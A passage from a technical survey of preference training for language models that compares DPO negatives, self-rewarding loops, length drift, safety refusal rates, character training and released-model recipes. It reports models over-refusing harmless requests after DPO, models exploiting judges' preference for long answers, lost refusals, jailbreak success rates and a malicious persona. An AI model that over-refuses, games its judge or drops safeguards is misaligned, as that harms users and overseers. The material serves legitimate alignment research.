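Here h_c and h_r are the model's representations of the two answers, and C is a constant that depends on the pair. If C stays bounded as the representations converge, the difference between the upward and downward pushes shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that text can vary smoothly, which it can't, so it suggests why the signal might weaken but can't reliably predict by how much.

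The ninefold figure may partly reflect how the gap was measured. The model picked the pairs using its own scores, while GPT-4o-mini measured the gap. If the two judges increasingly disagreed, the gap would shrink even if the model's answers stayed as varied as before.

### Anchored rejection, step by step

The proposed remedy, *anchored rejection*, keeps the initial model available as a source of bad answers. Each round has five steps:

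1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to every prompt.
2. The current model scores all fourteen.
3. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response.
4. The initial model's lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected response if it scores below the current model's lowest. Otherwise, the current model's lowest-scoring answer does.
5. DPO trains the current model on every pair whose chosen answer has the higher score, with the current model as the reference.

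Each round of the full temporal method involves two DPO runs. The first produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers to each prompt. The best of these replaces the chosen response if the current model scores it higher. The second run starts again from the current model and trains on the updated pairs. Wang and colleagues compare two rounds of this method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

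Old answers can keep training focused on faults that the model has mostly lost. Suppose 5% of the initial model's answers contain some fault, the current model has reduced that to 1%, and the judge always ranks a faulty answer last. If each prompt gets seven answers from the current model, about 7% of the rejected responses contain the fault. Adding seven answers from the initial model raises that to about 35%. Training then pushes much harder against the fault, but more of the training also goes to text that the current model seldom writes, where squeezing is most likely.

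### What old negatives did for speed

All the runs in the next table started from the same Llama-3.1-8B model, which had a win rate of 6.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and an average answer length of 1,324 characters. Each cell gives the win rate, with the length in brackets where Wang and colleagues report it. "Best answers only" means training the model to imitate its own highest-scoring answers.

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
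|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answers only, nothing rejected | 6.7 (1,385) | 7.3 (1,406) | 7.0 (1,451) | 5.6 (1,487) |
| SPIN | 5.3 (1,712) | 4.7 (1,150) | 4.7 (1,705) | 6.8 (1,404) |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 11.0 (1,567) | 15.7 (1,789) | 17.1 (1,865) | 19.7 (1,882) |
| Anchored rejection, no future model | 11.6 | 19.7 | 27.2 | 29.1 |
| Full temporal method | 19.1 (1,820) | 29.4 (2,063) | – | – |

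Anchored rejection reached a win rate of 19.7% after two rounds, while ordinary self-rewarding took four rounds to reach that level. After four rounds, anchored rejection reached 29.1%. By this measure, adding old negatives roughly doubled the speed of improvement. Two rounds of the full method and four rounds of anchored rejection both involve four DPO runs, and their final win rates were within half a point of each other, so the future model added little for the same amount of training.

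In the first round, the current model is the initial model, so the extra seven answers are no older than the others. Anchored rejection then differs only in taking the worst of fourteen answers instead of the worst of seven, which gave it an advantage of only 0.6 points. The advantage grew to 4 points in the second round and 10 in the third, as the current model moved away from the initial one. This makes it more likely that the age of the negatives mattered. But a larger pool might also help more in later rounds, and a run that drew fourteen answers from the current model in every round would settle the question.

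This ablation comes close to testing what happens when only one side of the pair is refreshed. Lanchantin and colleagues' results had suggested that fresh negatives might be useful when the chosen responses are fresh too. Both runs here used fresh chosen responses, but the run that could also use older negatives improved faster. That run still used a fresh negative whenever the fresh one scored lower, so the comparison favours a mixed pool over fresh negatives alone and doesn't show how well old negatives alone would work.

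The top row of the table shows how much of the gain depended on having rejected answers to train on. In the first round, imitating the model's best answers and ordinary self-rewarding started from the same model and used the same rule to pick the good answer. Imitation raised the win rate by 0.8 points and added 61 characters to the average answer, while self-rewarding raised the win rate by 5.0 points and added 243 characters. The two methods use different losses, so the rejected answers may not explain the whole difference.

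### Why the direction is less clear

A higher win rate means that GPT-4o preferred the model's answers more often, which could happen for many reasons, including their length. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates the result with the effect of length removed. After four rounds, anchored rejection leads ordinary self-rewarding by 9.4 points on the uncontrolled win rate and by 5.8 on the length-controlled one (25.7 against 19.9).

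The anchored model's answers were probably longer than the full method's, which were 2,063 characters long, but this is a guess from the gap between the two win rates. Before training, the length-controlled rate was 2.8 points above the ordinary one. After four rounds of anchored rejection it was 3.3 points below, while the full method ended only 1.5 points below.

Other models give a mixed picture. For the full method against ordinary self-rewarding, each at its last round:

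| Model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.2 against 3.4 | 3.4 against 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.9 against 18.1 | 34.0 against 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.2 against 27.6 | 30.6 against 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.7 against 32.9 | 38.7 against 35.6 |

The 3B model's whole advantage disappears after the correction for length. The Qwen model's mostly survives, so something besides length must have improved there.

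Tests outside chat give some evidence about the direction of drift. For Llama-3.1-8B, the full method raised the TruthfulQA score from 50.5% to 54.4%, while ordinary self-rewarding reached 51.9% at best. Code and mathematics scores rose too, but by less than 5 points. The full method also changed the chosen responses, and these results don't include a run with anchored rejection alone. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiments, rejecting the worst available answers also gave the highest TruthfulQA score.

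None of this measures where the probability went. The log-probabilities of fixed answers after each round would show that, as would counts of particular habits such as hedging or lists. Length is the only habit that several studies have tracked.

### Why answers grow longer

Answers often get longer when a model trains on pairs it wrote itself. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AIPO* with one round of DPO on a 7B Mistral model. They compared training on the dataset's answers with training on the model's own, using the same UltraFeedback prompts and ranking the answers with PairRM in both cases. The model trained on the dataset's answers wrote 1,623 characters on average, and the one trained on its own answers wrote 2,198. The second model also had a higher win rate, 25.2% against 16.4%, but the gap shrank to 23.7% against 20.8% after controlling for length. The length problem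 got worse when they trained over several rounds.

They blame the similarity of self-generated pairs:

| Source of both answers | Similarity of the pair | Log-probability per token, chosen | Log-probability per token, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.64 | −1.14 | −1.93 |
| The model itself | 0.86 | −0.27 | −0.27 |

They hypothesize that forcing a model to separate two similar and likely answers makes the gradient too large, which leads the model to produce long, less informative text. Wang and colleagues conclude instead that the similarity makes the gradient too small. Neither study measures the gradient over a training run, so the disagreement is unresolved.

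A simpler explanation fits both sets of results. The push towards the preferred answer and the push away from the rejected one cancel wherever the answers are alike, which leaves only the differences. Most differences between two samples from one model are accidental and average out over thousands of pairs. But if the judge slightly prefers longer answers, differences in length don't average out, and the overall push may be small but steadily favor length. Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings was an extreme case of this.

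*AIPO* remedies this by changing the weight on each pair. Let s be the reference's log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one. DPO subtracts β·s in its margin, while *AIPO* subtracts (1 + α)·β·s, with α around 0.05. Each pair's weight at the start of training is then σ(αβs), compared with one half in DPO. With β = 0.1, a pair starts with a weight of 0.62 if the chosen response is 100 nats more probable under the reference, and 0.38 if the rejected response is 100 nats more probable.

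Long answers usually have lower total probabilities, so the change tends to favour pairs whose chosen response is shorter. That makes it partly a length penalty, though Shen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (−0.47) between s and the difference in length. Their method also adds an imitation term on the chosen response. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% at 1,977 characters, compared with 38.8% at 2,066 for SPPO, another iterative method. With Mistral 7B, Shen and colleagues' method still produced answers of 2,423 characters.

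### Changing the labels and keeping the answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, offer a cleaner test of the judge's part in this. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has already gone through DPO and uses that training as the judge. An answer's score is

β · log [ π_t(y) / π_(t−1)(y) ]

or how much more probable the last round made it. The model writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and the highest and lowest scorers become the pair. The score adds up over tokens, so a long answer has more chances to accumulate a high total. In the first set of pairs, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

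To correct this, DICE subtracts a small penalty for each character and searches for the penalty that brings the average length difference closest to zero. A penalty of 0.023 brought the difference to −21 characters. DICE also mixes in pairs from the UltraFeedback data used for the model's original DPO training, to keep the model from forgetting what it learned there. The table shows results for each combination of these two techniques after one round with Zephyr-7B, which started with a length-controlled win rate of 12.7%.

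| Training pairs | Length penalty | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New only | None | 2,570 | 15.4 | 13.3 |
| New only | 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.3 | 18.9 |
| New only | 0.046 | 876 | 9.1 | 14.4 |
| Half new, half old | None | 2,600 | 19.1 | 15.9 |
| Half new, half old | 0.023 | 1,848 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| Half new, half old | 0.046 | 1,185 | 10.8 | 14.9 |

In the top three rows, the same model wrote the candidate answers and only the scoring rule changed, yet the average length after training ranged from 876 to 2,570 characters. Training a model on its own answers therefore does not inherently make them longer. The scoring rule determines whether answers get longer or shorter, and a strong enough penalty makes them very short.

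Old data alone had almost no effect on length (2,600 against 2,570), but it helped when combined with the penalty. This use of old data differs from anchored rejection because both answers in an old pair come from the fixed dataset. In the theory of repeated rounds, old samples also failed to stop a policy from concentrating on whatever the judge consistently preferred.

Reusing only old pairs was risky. When Zephyr trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs for a second round, its length-controlled win rate fell from 13.4% to 5.0%, and resetting the reference didn't prevent the fall. A Llama 3 model trained the same way kept a small gain. DICE improved both models in its second round, but Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement beyond three rounds.

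### Separating the judge from the negatives

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with SPPO and a similar method, GPO, using two types of judge in otherwise identical loops. One type was a standard Bradley–Terry reward model. The other was a *general preference model*, which compares answers along several dimensions and can represent cyclic preferences. Both types learned from the same preference data.

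| Method and size of judge | Length, Bradley–Terry judge | Length, general preference judge |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| SPPO, 8B | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| GPO, 2B | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| GPO, 8B | 1,969 | 3,249 |

The paper gives the lengths in the right-hand column (2,400 to 3,300) in tokens, but they are almost certainly in characters, the unit AlpacaEval uses for length. Changing the type of judge added 362 to 1,280 characters and lowered the length-controlled win rate in all four cases. Neither method trains on a simple pair of one chosen and one rejected response, so the comparison isolates the judge's influence on the loop but provides little evidence about the choice of negatives.

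The training method affected length as well as the judge. Umer and colleagues also used the 8B general preference model in their online method, which samples new answers at every step and rescales each dimension separately so that none can dominate. The trained model's answers averaged only 1,600 characters. When they rescaled all the dimensions together instead, the average rose to 2,104.

In self-rewarding, the judge also changes from round to round, which can amplify the harm from a few bad labels. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured this by corrupting labels until Llama-3.1-8B's scores for its own answers agreed with GPT-5's only 72% of the time. They compared two runs that shared the same first update, after which the judge kept changing with the model in one run and stayed frozen in the other. By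 the third round, answer quality had fallen by another 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 with the frozen one. When the initial agreement was 17%, the further falls were 48.8 and 6.0 points. Most of the later damage therefore came from the feedback between model and judge, which could also affect comparisons of old and new negatives in self-rewarding runs.

Wang and colleagues' experiments with outside judges help check that. They repeated the ordinary and temporal methods with two versions of Auto-J, a model built to evaluate answers. Neither version's scoring changed between rounds. The table gives final win rates for Llama-3.1-8B, with length-controlled rates in brackets.

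| Judge during training | Ordinary self-rewarding | Full temporal method |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 19.7 (19.9) | 29.4 (27.9) |
| Auto-J 6B | 22.4 (21.0) | 28.6 (22.3) |
| Auto-J 13B | 28.9 (19.6) | 35.4 (19.9) |

The temporal method had the higher win rate with every judge, so its advantage doesn't depend on a model grading itself. But after the correction for length, its final lead was 8 points with self-grading, about 1 with the smaller Auto-J and almost zero with the larger one. With the larger Auto-J, the temporal method's second round raised the ordinary win rate from 31.3% to 35.4% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 26.6% to 19.9%. A fixed judge avoids the feedback that Zhu and colleagues describe, but if it is biased toward long answers, it rewards them in every round. A wider gap between chosen and rejected answers may then help the model learn that bias faster.

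## Tests of safety behaviour and character after training

Knowledge benchmarks and chat win rates can miss changes in what a model refuses or permits and in how it sounds. Studies that measure these changes directly suggest that how the rejected responses compare with the chosen ones matters more than the source of the rejected responses alone.

### Seven ways of building safety pairs

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues compared seven ways of building preference pairs for six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each model to imitate 100,000 answers, half of them from the SafeRLHF safety dataset. In every run, they then trained the model with DPO for three epochs on pairs for the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts.

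The table averages results over the six models. The first measure is attack success, which GPT-4o judged on 100 harmful requests. The second counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase, whether harmful or not.

| Chosen | Rejected | Attack success (%) | No stock refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's preferred answer | Model's own | 57 | 86 |
| Larger model's | Model's own | 55 | 85 |
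| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54 | 77 |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | 28 | 63 |
| Dataset's preferred answer | Dataset's other answer | 26 | 74 |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22 | 36 |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14 | 54 |

Training entirely on a model's own answers gave the lowest attack success rate in all six cases. For every model, the three highest rates came from training it to reject its own answer in favour of one from another source. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with harmful prompts from a second dataset. Their results don't include the models before DPO, so they don't show whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

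The second measure captures differences in how a model responds that the attack success rate does not. After training on its own answers, one Mistral model had an attack success rate of 3%, and 68% of its answers lacked a stock refusal phrase. After training on the pool of eleven models, the figures were 5% and 12%.

General ability barely differed across the seven methods, with each model's average score on five benchmarks varying by at most two points. These scores came from separate runs on UltraFeedback prompts, so no trained model was given both kinds of test. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more. Training a model to prefer GPT-4o's answers to its own gave TruthfulQA scores 4 to 11 points higher than training on pairs of its own answers, while one Mistral model scored 6 points lower on MMLU.

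### Mismatched sources or wrong labels

Two rows of the table have the same chosen answers, the ones that people preferred in the dataset, and differ only in their rejected answers. Replacing the dataset's rejected answers with the model's own (on-policy negatives) raised attack success by 27 to 37 points, depending on the model. But on-policy negatives gave the best results when the model had also written the chosen answers. The mismatch between the sources of the chosen and rejected answers is therefore a more likely cause of the increase than on-policy negatives themselves.

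Wang and colleagues think the mismatch lets a model learn style instead of safety, which would explain why the loss on pairs with GPT-4o's answers fell almost to zero so quickly. They trained a linear classifier to score answers from 0 (rejected) to 1 (chosen). With GPT-4o's answers as chosen, the scores clustered near 0 and 1, while with self-generated pairs, the scores of chosen and rejected answers overlapped much more. Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest when chosen and rejected answers were moderately easy to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the safety signal may be weak or inconsistent when the answers are too hard to separate.

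They couldn't find the stylistic cue, though. In one model trained to prefer the dataset's answers to its own, attack success was 51%. It was 49% after matching the average lengths of the two sets of answers, 60% after removing stray formatting marks, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores.

Wrong labels could also explain the result. In the three worst conditions, a rule labelled the model's own answer as rejected even if it was the safer of the two. In the other four, a person or a reward model compared the answers. If the model refuses 60% of harmful requests and the chosen answers refuse only 50%, then by the ratio formula DPO aims at a policy that refuses 50% at β = 1 and less than 3% at β = 0.1. Having a reward model compare GPT-4o's answer with the model's own would help to separate the two explanations. The paper lists this version but omits it from its full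 table of safety results.

### When both answers are refusals

Training can lower refusal even when a judge always prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. Razin and colleagues worked with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and PairRM chose between answers with the same label.

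DPO on these pairs made both models refuse less, when it should have made them refuse more. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. Likelihood displacement then moved probability from refusals to compliance, much as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" had raised the probability of "Yes". Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the tie-breaker didn't cause the effect. Refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal.

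The *CHES* (centered hidden embedding similarity) score from Razin and colleagues' theory identifies the harmful pairs. The length-adjusted score tended to be higher for pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals than for pairs with one of each. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, refusal rates fell again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though filtering raised refusal rates more.

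Razin and colleagues also tried pairs made of other models' answers, labelled by people. DPO on these pairs didn't lower refusal rates, and the chosen responses became more probable. On-policy pairs were therefore the harmful ones in their experiments, but the safest in *More is Less*. This may be due to how much the two answers in each pair differed. In *More is Less*, the models had only been through SFT, and a reward model picked the best and worst of several samples. Razin and colleagues drew only two samples from models that usually refused.

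*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found the same lack of contrast with a Mixtral model trained to reason about safety policies. In the model's ranked answers to 3,000 new prompts, the chosen and rejected reasoning followed the policies almost equally well.

Filtering is simple, but *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* argues that it discards useful information along with the harmful pairs. Its method makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines the results into an update, so pairs with similar responses can guide training without passing through the DPO loss. The paper reports gains in chat win rates, which don't measure whether the method would protect refusals.

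### Refusing too much, or not at all

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, measured both attack success rates and refusals of harmless requests that contain alarming words, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. They trained base models from eight families with SFT and then preference optimization on SafeRLHF pairs. DPO gave some of the lowest attack success rates, but the models refused more of the harmless requests and wrote worse answers. IPO caused little extra refusal and only slightly improved safety. Both methods used the same pairs, so the loss also affects how much a model refuses.

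In one paper's tests on Llama 3.1, changing β didn't predictably limit how far DPO moved the model from the reference. The paper's own method adds a term that pulls the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses back towards their reference values, which resists a fall in either one. This method came close to DPO's safety without DPO's extra refusals.

Chosen responses can also cause over-refusal. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sets of safety pairs that both use the SFT model's ordinary answer as the rejected response. Training on chosen refusals written by people made the model refuse too often and lose other skills. The model learned to refuse unsafe requests without these problems when the chosen refusals were ones it had generated itself, following a system prompt. The report attributes the difference to the human-written refusals being improbable under the SFT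 model, but gives no refusal rates.

Improbable refusals may also be easier to undo. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that models learn a stock refusal much as they would any arbitrary sentence. In one test, training on a fixed refusal produced a gradient about as large as training on an unrelated fixed sentence, and eight times as large as training on answers written for each request. For DPO, they sample candidates from the current model and choose a safe, helpful answer over a terse refusal.

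They report that safety then survives later fine-tuning better, with both DPO and SFT, though much of it can still be lost. In one SFT test on a Mistral model, the share of harmful answers rose from 11% to 70% after further training on harmless data. With the other types of safety answer they tried, it ended between 73% and 87%.

DPO sometimes barely changes a model's safety behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. One used pairs from a dataset and another used pairs the model had generated. Training margins and accuracy looked good, but the model kept complying. The paper attributes this to the small dataset and the model's strong existing tendency to comply.

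### Wrong labels and the order of pairs

DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model orders against their labels. At a margin of −3, a pair's weight is about 0.95, so a few mislabelled safety pairs can have a large effect. *CompassDPO* (2026) uses the margin to limit this effect. After a warm-up period, it softens the loss on a limited number of pairs that oppose the direction of training so far. It also reduces the influence of pairs with unusually high losses. Neither step needs a reward model or extra labels.

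On four models trained on SafeRLHF, *CompassDPO* was more robust than DPO and several variants, especially when the experimenters deliberately flipped labels. That robustness could help with rules that label pairs by source, although the experiments did not test different sources of rejected responses. *CompassDPO* may be less useful if style is the problem. If a model learns GPT-4o's style in the first few steps, that style would become the established direction, and a pair that teaches something about safety could then look like a mistake.

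*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* instead arranges the pairs by difficulty and updates the reference policy during training. Averaged over three model families, this method lowered harmful responses on unfamiliar types of prompt by 16% and jailbreak success by 20%. Updating the reference policy hadn't helped in Gorbatovski and colleagues' safety test, so the order of the pairs may be responsible, though the two studies used different models and attacks.

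### Values and style

Bold headings and answer length drift easily because the two responses in a pair often differ in them. Opinions may drift less because paired responses seldom differ in opinion. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT on real conversations raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points in one Llama model. In a comparison of preference methods, DPO on UltraFeedback changed the share of supportive, neutral or opposed answers by at most 13 points on the three topics reported.

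The chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values, so they provide little signal for changing a model's values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that deliberately differed in values, preference training changed the models' stances by amounts that depended on the method. Even with UltraFeedback, DPO caused some drift, making neutral answers 10 to 13 points less common on all three topics.

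Similar reasoning may explain a result in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), which trained models to reflect the opinions of particular groups. It compared SFT and DPO on the same pairs, for 52 combinations of model and group. DPO matched the group's opinions better in 83% of cases and kept the models close to their original style. SFT made every model more direct, by more than a point on a five-point scale. SFT trains models to imitate the chosen answers, including their style, while DPO gives them little push toward a style that the rejected answers share.

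### Character training

Developers can also use the difference between chosen and rejected answers to give a model a new character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 11 personas, including humorous, loving, sycophantic and deliberately malicious ones. The chosen responses were a teacher model's in-character answers to prompts, written by GLM 4.5 Air. The rejected responses were the ordinary answers to the same prompts from the student model, which was Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B. After DPO, each student wrote reflections on its character and conversations with itself, then was trained on both with SFT.

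Like the worst pairs in *More is Less*, these pairs use an outside model's answer as the chosen response and the student's own answer as the rejected one. But here the developers want the student to learn the difference in style.

Maiya and colleagues measured the direction of drift by telling each model to adopt one of two traits without naming it. A judge guessed the trait from the model's answer, and 25,000 such guesses gave a ranking of about 150 traits. Training raised the desired traits and lowered their opposites, although the persona descriptions listed only desired behaviour. For example, the loving persona and the flourishing persona, which puts humanity's wellbeing first, both made the model less arrogant, while the malicious persona made it more argumentative.

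The three students' rankings also became more alike, with their average correlation rising from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving persona. The shared persona could explain this, but so could the shared teacher, because its answers also differed from the students' in ways unrelated to the persona. Using the teacher's own out-of-character answers as the rejected examples would remove most of those other differences and leave mainly the persona.

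The rankings come from the finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of DPO. Another test compares the students after DPO alone with the students after the full training. The original model answered a question in its usual manner, the trained model continued the conversation, and a classifier tried to identify the persona. The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after DPO alone to 0.95 after the full training for the Llama student, from 0.66 to 0.86 for the Qwen student, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for the Gemma student. After DPO alone, the students more often slipped back into the ordinary assistant's manner.

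Maiya and colleagues report little change in general ability, except with the malicious persona, which lowered the Llama student's MMLU score from 67.4% to 53.9%. But some of the other changes are hard to dismiss as noise. With the loving persona, the Qwen student's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 47.4%, while its score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, rose from 59.5% to 70.0%.

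## Recipes of released models

Developers' technical reports show which choices teams keep when they have to release a working model. Some include *ablations*, tests in which the team changes one part of the recipe and trains again. Ablations give much better evidence about causes than comparisons between released models, which usually differ in base model, prompts, SFT data, judge and loss as well as in their rejected responses. Teams choose settings by benchmark scores and rarely report KL or log-probabilities, so drift mostly appears in their reports as a side effect they had to fix.

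Five reports give enough detail to compare their recipes. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a 7B chat model trained with an early DPO recipe. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers Meta's models of up to 405 billion parameters. *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) come from the Allen Institute for AI, which also released the training data. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) covers two reasoning models for Japanese and English.

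| Model | Chosen response | Rejected response | Labeller | Reported side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Best of four answers by other models | Random pick from the other three | GPT-4 | Perfect accuracy on the training pairs after one epoch |
| Llama 3 | Better of two answers by recent Llama 3 models, sometimes edited | The other answer | People | Repetitive endings and sudden stops |
| Tülu 3 | Best of four answers, mostly by other models | Random pick from the lower-scoring ones | GPT-4o | – |
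| Olmo 3 Think | Qwen3-32B's answer | Qwen3-0.6B's answer | Size rule | Slightly worse instruction following |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | As for Think, or the best from a pool of models | As for Think, or the worst from the pool | Size rule or GPT-4.1 | Longer answers |
| LLM-jp-4 | Best of four answers by its own SFT model | Worst of the four | gpt-oss-120b | – |

Llama 3 went through six rounds and the others through one. Zephyr, Tülu 3 and LLM-jp-4 used the SFT model as the reference, and the others probably did too, since that is the default in DPO.

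### A random negative or the worst one

Zephyr's pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the rejected answer in each pair, Tunstall and colleagues used a random lower-scoring answer instead of the worst one, to add variety and make the task harder. They also tested how much training on the pairs added over training on the chosen answers alone. MT-Bench is a chat test that GPT-4 grades out of ten, and AlpacaEval here is the original version, which compares a model's answers with those of an older, weaker model.

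| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then imitating the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1 |
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |

Training the model to imitate the chosen answers made it worse, while DPO on the same answers paired with rejected ones improved its MT-Bench score. The gain on AlpacaEval was within the margin of error. Two more epochs of DPO helped further, even though the model already ranked every training pair correctly.

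Tülu 3 kept the random choice. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues updated this kind of pipeline with a better judge and newer models for writing the answers, but the results were no better than with the previous generation's dataset. They suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, which left little contrast within a pair. So they made sure that every set of candidates included answers from weaker models, and then began rejecting the worst answer. The average below covers nine benchmarks.

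| Preference data for a 7B model | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 83.2 |
| Previous generation's pairs | 55.5 | 35.2 | 84.5 |
| New models and judge | 55.4 | 47.5 | 80.8 |
| + weaker models among the candidates | 56.3 | 44.4 | 81.9 |
| + worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B only | 57.6 | 46.1 | 78.6 |
| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 | 49.8 | 83.0 |

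Rejecting the worst answer raised the average by 1.1 points and improved all nine scores. It seems to have changed nothing else about the pairs, so this ablation is the closest in these reports to a controlled test of negatives. The result agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding on UltraFeedback. The last row is less clear-cut, because more than two thirds of the gain over the Qwen pairs alone came from BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

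The Tülu 3 team also constructed some negatives. They had GPT-4o relax one constraint in a prompt, then used the answer to the altered prompt as the rejected answer to the original. According to *Tulu 3*, adding these pairs clearly improved IFEval scores, which measure how well a model follows this kind of constraint, with little effect on the average score. Recombining UltraFeedback's existing answers into six times as many pairs didn't help.

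### The model's own answers or other models'

After each round of Llama 3's training, the team deployed several versions of the model, trained on different data, and showed annotators answers from two of them. DPO used only pairs in which the annotators clearly preferred one answer. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the team trained the reward model on all the accumulated comparisons but used mainly the latest batches for DPO, so that the text stayed close to what the current model would write. Meta therefore left most of its many old-policy negatives out of DPO, which is the opposite of anchored rejection. But dropping an old pair also drops its chosen response, and the paper reports no ablation of this choice.

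Tülu 3 took most of the answers in its preference data from other models. In 19,444 pairs, or about 7% of the final mix for the 8B model, one answer came from the SFT model and the other from a different model. Including these pairs gave a better average score than using only other models' answers. GPT-4o could prefer either answer in a pair, so the gain may have come from the chosen answers, the rejected answers or both.

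The LLM-jp-4 team went further and used only the SFT model's own answers. The judge scored four answers to each prompt from 1 to 10, and for ordinary prompts the team kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. This filter removes the low-contrast pairs that caused problems in several earlier experiments. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* gives no scores from before DPO, so the effect of this stage is unknown. On-policy pairs may have no effect, as the *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* team found when trying to teach refusal.

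Olmo 3 Think's DPO data contained no text from the model itself. The chosen answers came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Ettinger and colleagues found that further supervised training on the chosen answers lowered their SFT model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9, which showed that Geng and colleagues' delta learning worked in practice. They also chose this method partly because there were too few open reasoning models to build a varied pool.

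The filter covered only the chosen answers, removing those in which the model identified itself as another developer's. If only rejected answers contain "I am Qwen", DPO discourages the phrase. That is useful here, but DPO would also discourage any harmless habit that a filter removed only from the chosen answers.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that DPO on the same Olmo 3 reasoning pairs at first made its model less accurate. This was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. The team suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across experts, which they had set up for much higher learning rates. DPO changed the top expert for 54% of tokens with those mechanisms on and 5% with them off. Without this check, the team could easily have blamed the negatives for the lost accuracy.

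### Changes to the loss

Llama 3's developers made two changes to stabilize DPO. First, they excluded formatting tokens, including the one that ends a response, from the loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and rejected responses, so DPO tries to raise and lower their probability at the same time. The team suspected that this caused repetitive endings and sudden stops. Liu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since the end-of-answer token was among those that lost the most probability. Second, they added an imitation term on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2, partly to prevent likelihood displacement.

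*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, describes a similar imitation term but nearly the opposite treatment of formatting. After the main DPO stage, the team ran another DPO stage to repair formatting errors, in which only the formatting tokens counted toward the loss. This kept DPO from lowering the probability of sound reasoning in a rejected response just because its formatting was wrong.

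Tülu 3 used a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over each response's tokens, to reduce the bias towards length. In early tests on UltraFeedback, the choice of settings mattered a great deal:

| What varied in Tülu 3's tests | Range of average scores |
|---|---|
| β, learning rate and number of epochs, with length-averaged DPO | 46.8–57.3 |
| Mixture of preference data | 60.5–62.3 |
| Judge | 56.6–57.3 |

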